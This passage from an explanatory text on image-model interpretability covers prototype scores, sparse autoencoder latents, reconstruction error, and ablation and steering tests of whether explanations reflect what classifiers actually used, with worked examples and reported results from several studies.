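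Encoding groups of patches separately is not always enough to show which groups affected the prediction most. SOP, an earlier network that does this, retained only 11.6% of the evidence after removal, so its contributions came mostly from the right pixels, but its correlation was 0.04.

### What a user can say about a prediction

A reader of the sparrow explanation can see that the head prototype contributed 3.93 points, because that number is part of the calculation. They can also recompute the sum without those points and find that the network would have chosen Brewer's sparrow. If the design uses projection, they can identify the training photograph and grid position that supplied the prototype.

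The explanation "because of this region" needs to be tested on the photograph itself. The user can cover the highlighted head and recompute the prototype's score, then restore the head and cover everything else. If the score is still 3.30 with the head covered, about 84% of the original 3.93 points did not need the head, and the explanation should not credit the head with all of them. If the score drops sharply when the head is covered and stays close to 3.93 when only the head is visible, the explanation is well supported for this photograph. Testing "because of the striped crown" also requires changing the stripes while leaving the rest of the head alone.

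The result can depend on what is used to cover a region, so trying more than one option is useful. When Tomczyk and colleagues removed parts from PDiscoFormer's pictures, 66% of the evidence remained if they covered the parts with a plain colour, but 108% remained if they used a blurred copy.

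## Testing whether autoencoder explanations show what the model used

A prototype network computes its predictions from its prototype scores, but an image model does not use the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to make predictions. Researchers fit the SAE to the model's embeddings after training, and removing it would not change any prediction. Saying that a classifier used a "red wing" latent can therefore only mean that its prediction depended on the part of the embedding that the latent describes, which is the latent's direction multiplied by its activation.

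### Splitting a class score

The dependence is easiest to calculate when the SAE describes the final embedding x and a linear classifier follows. The classifier computes each class score as w · x + c, where w holds the weights for that class and c is a constant. The embedding is the SAE's reconstruction plus the reconstruction error e:

x = Σ zᵢdᵢ + b + e

Here zᵢ is the activation of latent i, dᵢ is its direction, and b is the SAE's own constant vector. Putting this into the class score gives

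score = Σ zᵢ(w · dᵢ) + (w · b + c) + w · e

The first term is a sum of latent contributions, the second is the same for every image, and the third is the error's contribution.

Suppose a photograph scores 3.1 for red-winged blackbird and only two latents are active. A "red wing" latent has an activation of 2.0 and a w · d of 0.9, so it contributes 1.8. A "black body" latent contributes 1.5 × 0.4, or 0.6. With a constant of 0.1, these add up to 2.5. The remaining 0.6, almost a fifth of the score, comes from the error, so the named latents don't explain it.

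A small reconstruction error can still change a class score substantially. In the earlier worked example, the SAE rebuilt the embedding (2, 2, 1) as (1.68, 2.24, 1), with an error of less than 2% of the embedding's squared length. For a class with the weights (0.8, −0.6, 0), the original embedding scores 0.4 and the rebuilt one scores 0. The reconstruction loses the whole score because the class weights point in the direction that the SAE left out.

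A latent can also add a lot to the winning score without determining which class wins. Suppose the same photograph scores 2.4 for tricoloured blackbird, which also has a red wing patch, and the "red wing" latent contributes 1.5 of that. Without the latent, the predicted class still leads by 1.3 to 0.9. The latent supplied more than half of the winning score but only 0.3 of the 0.7-point lead.

The split is exact for any dictionary, even one with random directions, so its exactness is not evidence that the latents are meaningful. The split works only when everything after the SAE is linear. For an SAE on an earlier layer, researchers have to change the embedding, run the rest of the model and check how the output changes.

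### How much the error leaves out

*Beyond Semantics* measured the unexplained variance of SAEs on twelve image encoders, using ImageNet validation images and about 30 active latents per vector. It ranged from 3.0% for a SigLIP2 model to 21.5% for a DeiT3 model. For one DINOv2 model, it was 3.9% over all vectors but 0.1% for a small group of outliers with unusually large values.

Such outliers can make an SAE look better than it is. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a vision model in which one direction accounts for 96% of the variance in the embeddings. The SAE left only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but it left about 34% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. If the classifier relies mostly on the rest of the embedding, the 34% figure is the relevant one.

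### Putting the rebuilt embedding in place of the original

A more direct check is to feed the rebuilt embedding into the rest of the model and measure how much accuracy falls. Lim and colleagues did this with PatchSAE. CLIP classified 68.25% of ImageNet photographs correctly with its own embeddings and 64.82% with the rebuilt ones. At least 3.4% of the predictions therefore went from right to wrong, and others may have changed without affecting the total.

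Switching off all the latents reduced accuracy to 0.1%. This drop is expected, because with no active latents the SAE passes on the same constant vectors for every photograph. The model then gives every photograph the same label, which is right for one class in a thousand.

A good result in the replacement test shows that the latents together preserve most of what the model needs, but not that any one of them represents a sensible concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial embeddings built from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the true directions, and the other three found only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

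### Switching latents off

Ablating a latent by zeroing it and passing on the rebuilt embedding changes two things at once, because the reconstruction error disappears as well. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, avoid this by storing the error first and adding it back after the edit. The result is the original embedding with one change:

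x′ = x + (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)dᵢ

Ablation sets the new activation zᵢ′ to zero. In the linear example, ablating "red wing" lowers the score from 3.1 to 1.3, exactly as the split predicts. The effect is harder to predict in earlier layers because later layers may amplify the change or compensate for it.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) compared ablating a latent with blurring the part of the image where it was active. The classifier, a ConvNeXt, sorted aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma chose eight latents with recognisable themes, such as landing gear and cabin windows, and tested each on the 50 patches that activated it most.

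| Change | Fall in the correct class's score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the latent's strongest patch | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| Blur the 3 by 3 patches around the strongest | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur 3 by 3 random patches | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Set the latent to zero everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |
| Set a random latent to zero everywhere | 0.000 | 0% |

Ablating the latents had about a fiftieth of the effect of blurring the larger regions, so most of the evidence in those regions reached the classifier in other ways. A researcher who had only the blurring results might conclude that the classifier relies on a landing-gear latent. Sharma suggests the evidence is spread over many latents and that future studies should ablate related ones together.

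The random latents are a weak control. If a latent chosen at random from the dictionary's 8,192 is inactive on a photograph, setting it to zero changes nothing. A better control would be a latent about as active on the same photograph as the one being tested.

Lim and colleagues ablated larger groups of latents. For each ImageNet class, they switched off the latents that were active most often in its training photographs. Accuracy fell sharply as they removed more of these latents, while removing the same number of random latents, or of latents common across the whole dataset, had little effect until the groups became large. This is good evidence that CLIP's predictions depend on the information in the class-specific latents, but because the latents were removed in groups, it doesn't support the name given to any single one.

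In the same work, Lim and colleagues compared CLIP with MaPLe, a version of CLIP adapted to new tasks by adding a few learned input vectors. On a set of flower photographs, adaptation raised accuracy on the classes used for training from 56% to 88%, but about 11 latents per class stayed strongly active and almost none switched between strong and weak. The adapted model evidently connected largely the same concepts to different classes. A list of active latents would therefore have looked nearly identical for the two models, even when only one classified the image correctly.

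Running an ablation for every latent is slow, so researchers often estimate which latents matter. One shortcut is to train a probe and rank latents by how well they predict the answer. Another is to use the gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's output is to a small change in each latent. In language models, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found that gradient estimates correctly predicted the direction of an ablation's effect far more often than probe-based ones.

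### Adding latents back

Ablation tests whether latents are necessary. Researchers test whether they are sufficient by switching off all the latents and then restoring them in order of importance. A latent can be sufficient without being necessary, for example when a second latent carries the same information.

Work on circuits, which are networks of connected latents from several layers, has standard measures for both questions. Let m be the model's score for a class. The faithfulness of a circuit is

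(m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with everything − m with nothing)

Suppose the full score is 3.1, the score with every latent ablated is 0.1, and the score with only five latents restored is 2.5. Faithfulness is then 2.4 / 3.0, or 80%. Completeness is the same calculation with only those five latents ablated, so a low value is better.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, trained SAEs on every layer of three vision transformers. They traced circuits backwards from the predicted class and replaced the activations of everything outside a circuit with their median values. The table gives faithfulness averaged over circuits of different sizes, on 1,500 ImageNet photographs.

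| Circuit made of | Transformer trained with class labels | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected latents | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Random latents | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random neurons | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |

These are among the strongest results for SAEs on image models, because the selected latents beat both random latents and neurons by a wide margin. The completeness results are less informative, because removing random latents eliminated 78% to 90% of the score, compared with more than 99% for the selected ones. The method also lets a circuit include each layer's reconstruction error, so its faithfulness can depend partly on a component that nobody can name.

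Kim, Kim and colleagues also checked the connections inside the circuits by ablating the latents in one layer and measuring how far the activations of the circuit's later latents fell. They fell by about 54% on average, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits. The arrows in a circuit diagram therefore reflect some real dependence between latents, but many of the later latents remain partly active without the earlier ones that supposedly produce them.

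*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) replaces SAEs with cross-layer transcoders. Like an SAE, a transcoder is an approximation fitted after the model is trained, but it learns to predict the output of a computing step from the step's input, whereas an SAE only reconstructs a vector. On CLIP, transcoder circuits were on average 24.4% more faithful than SAE circuits with the same dictionary size and sparsity.

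They also replaced the ten most important concepts for a class with their average activations and measured accuracy on 50 ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell from 60% to 22% for CLIP, from 70% to 44% for a transformer trained with labels, and from 76% to 62% for DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. Replacing random concepts instead raised CLIP's accuracy to 66%, so changes of several points can occur without removing anything important, but the drops for CLIP and the label-trained transformer are much larger than that.

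Researchers can also restore pixels instead of latents, to find out what activates a latent. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) starts with a blank picture and adds patches of a photograph until a latent in CLIP recovers its activation. Patches that an attribution method identified as causes of the activation restored it much better than the patches where the latent was most active. When an explanation points to a region and names a latent, ablating the latent therefore tests what the latent did to the score, but not whether the region activated it.

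### Steering a latent

Ablation shows that a latent mattered, but not whether its name is right. Steering tests the name by using it to predict how changing the latent will change the output. For example, Stevens and colleagues used a photograph that a classifier built on CLIP labels "blue jay". They selected the bird's wing, found a latent that responds to blue feathers, and lowered its activation. The prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage.

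In a second example, a classifier built on DINOv2 labels each patch of a beach scene. When Stevens and colleagues suppressed a "sand" latent, the classifier relabeled the sandy patches as "earth, ground" and "water", and the labels in the rest of the scene hardly changed.

Both results fit the names well, and the second also shows that the edit didn't disturb everything else. But these are individual cases that people found by exploring an interactive tool, and there is no count of how often such predictions fail. The nutcracker might also be the classifier's second choice for this photograph, in which case any edit that weakens "blue jay" could produce it. Applying the same amount of suppression to other latents that support "blue jay" would test this. *From Activation to Intervention* argues more generally that a change in the predicted category does not identify the visual property that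 caused it.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested steering on all 65,536 latents of an SAE trained on CLIP. They connected CLIP to LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images, and asked it to describe a plain white picture in one word. For each latent, they set its activation to a fixed value across the whole picture and compared LLaVA's answer with the name CLIP-Dissect had given the latent. A latent named "dishwasher" produced the answer "dishwasher", but one named "file cabinet" produced "fax" and one named "rubble" produced "shadow".

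| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low interpretability | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| High interpretability | 19.9% | 18.8% |

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that most latents are weak in at least one respect. That is partly a result of the definitions, because "high" means above the average for this dictionary. If half of the latents were above average on each of the two scores and the scores were unrelated, three quarters would count as weak on at least one.

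The table shows that the two scores are only weakly related. About 39% of latents have high interpretability and 44% have high steerability. If the scores were unrelated, 17% would have both, and 18.8% do. A latent with a clear name is therefore only slightly more likely than others to move LLaVA's answer towards that name.

Kulkarni and colleagues also found that the concepts a user wants are often missing. When they used a list of 20,000 common English words, only 28% of the words were the best name for any latent. The share was 73% and 55% for two lists of concepts related to ImageNet, the dataset they had trained the SAE on, and 96% for Broden's 1,197 concepts. CLIP-Dissect names every latent, so 65,536 latents can easily cover a short list even if the matches are poor, while a word on a long list can go unused because a near-synonym matches better.

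Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) report that 10% to 15% of both neurons and SAE latents are steerable. By that measure, an SAE's advantage is that it has many more units, and so thousands more steerable ones.

### Removing the background from a decision

Waterbirds is a dataset for testing whether a classifier relies on the background. Most of its waterbirds appear on water and most of its landbirds on land, so a classifier can learn to use the background and then misclassify a waterbird in a forest. If an explanation correctly identifies the latents that represent the background, removing them should correct such errors.

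Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) show this in *Inside the Visual Mind* for one photograph of a waterbird on land, using their toolbox ViSAE. The classifier first predicted "landbird" with 54% confidence. Setting the "tree" and "rock" latents to zero changed the prediction to "waterbird" with 89% confidence, and doubling them raised the confidence in "landbird" to 94%. Both results are what we would expect from the latents' names, which is better evidence than a single change. Across all the waterbirds on land, the paper reports a 48.2% improvement in accuracy.

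Chen, Li and Peng, three of the same researchers, found a much smaller benefit from SAEs in the work on transcoders. They traced circuits for land and water backgrounds, treated concepts found in only one of the two circuits as background, and replaced those concepts' activations with their averages.

| Concepts removed | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 48% |
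| Random active concepts | 100% | 22% |
| Background, standard SAE | 99% | 53% |
| Background, BatchTopK SAE | 97% | 56% |
| Background, transcoder | 95% | 71% |

The results may differ because the latents were chosen differently. In the ViSAE example, the removed latents have names that refer to land, whereas in this experiment the concepts were selected automatically. Poor steering results can therefore come from either the wrong choice of latents or a poor dictionary.

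The random control shows why such comparisons are necessary. Removing random active concepts pushed nearly every bird towards "landbird", which raised accuracy on landbirds and halved it on waterbirds. An edit that pushed all birds towards "waterbird" would raise accuracy on waterbirds and could be mistaken for a fix. The transcoder lowered accuracy on landbirds by only 3 points while raising it on waterbirds by 23, so a general push is an unlikely explanation. Results for landbirds on water would be a stronger check.

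### Embeddings the model never meets

All of these edits can create embeddings that no photograph would produce. If one latent represents yellow bellies and another represents goldfinches, ablating only the first leaves an embedding of a goldfinch without a yellow belly. LLaVA's white picture with "dishwasher" in every patch is even more unusual. The output may then change because the input is unfamiliar, which would reveal little about how the model processes ordinary photographs.

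A common precaution is to replace an activation with its average or median instead of zero. This helps with latents that are active on most images, but for a latent active on only 1% of them, the average is already close to zero. Keeping the reconstruction error and making small edits both leave the embedding closer to the original. *From Activation to Intervention* also edits patch latents only in the patches that account for 80% of the latent's total activation. The most useful precaution is probably a control edit of the same size along another active latent, since it would give the model about as unusual an input.

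An ablation that doesn't change the prediction is also ambiguous. If an SAE has split "red wing" into three latents, ablating one of them may do nothing because the other two still carry the information. The predicted class might also lead by so much that it stays on top even after losing real evidence, which is a reason to report changes in the score as well as in the predicted class.

### The same tests on random dictionaries

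Steering and ablation results would mean less if an SAE that had learned little did equally well. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on language models by training ordinary SAEs alongside versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. In one version, the latents' directions were fixed. In another, each direction could move only if its cosine similarity to its starting point remained at least 0.8.

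| Test on language models | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting labelled properties from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most relevant because it reports a steering test and the partly random SAEs did no worse. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests cannot certify that an SAE has learned a meaningful set of concepts. However, these baselines still learned most of their weights from data, and a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves many possible directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. The results therefore show that good scores don't require fully learned directions, but they don't show that training is useless.

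The evidence is weaker for image models. Korznikov and colleagues compared random and trained SAEs on CLIP only by visual inspection. The controls in the vision experiments above are mostly random latents from a trained dictionary. They show that the selected latents matter more than others in the same SAE, but not that a trained SAE explains the model better than a random one would. Repeating the circuit or Waterbirds experiments with partly random SAEs would test this. Until then, a successful edit is stronger evidence about the edited direction than about the dictionary it came from.

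### Classifiers that see only the latents

The error term disappears if a new classifier takes the latents as its only inputs. Rao and colleagues, who name latents after the nearest word in CLIP's text space, built such a model by training a linear layer on the activations of an SAE. Each class score is then

score = Σ vᵢzᵢ + c

where vᵢ is the learned weight for latent i. If "red wing" contributes 1.8 and "black body" contributes 0.6, with a constant of 0.1, the score is 2.5 and nothing is left over. The latents are now part of the decision, as prototypes are in a prototype network.

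However, this explains only the new classifier. The original gave the photograph 3.1 points, 0.6 of which came from information that the new one never receives. The two may rely on different evidence even if they agree on the species in most photographs. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) discusses a similar problem in language models. It calls the model that runs on rebuilt embeddings a proxy and argues that the proxy's faithfulness to the original needs separate certification.

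Whether this matters depends on whether the existing classifier can be replaced. A museum that wants to sort its bird photographs could adopt the new one if it is accurate enough, and the explanations would then describe the system that does the sorting. An auditor who has to explain a classifier that a company already uses cannot switch to another.

Even for the new classifier, the sum is exact only in terms of activations. The "red wing" latent may have the wrong name, or activate more weakly on some species because of absorption. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that such classifiers inherit the SAE's weaknesses, including missing concepts. If no latent separates two similar sparrows, the linear layer must separate them using combinations of latents whose names don't describe the difference.
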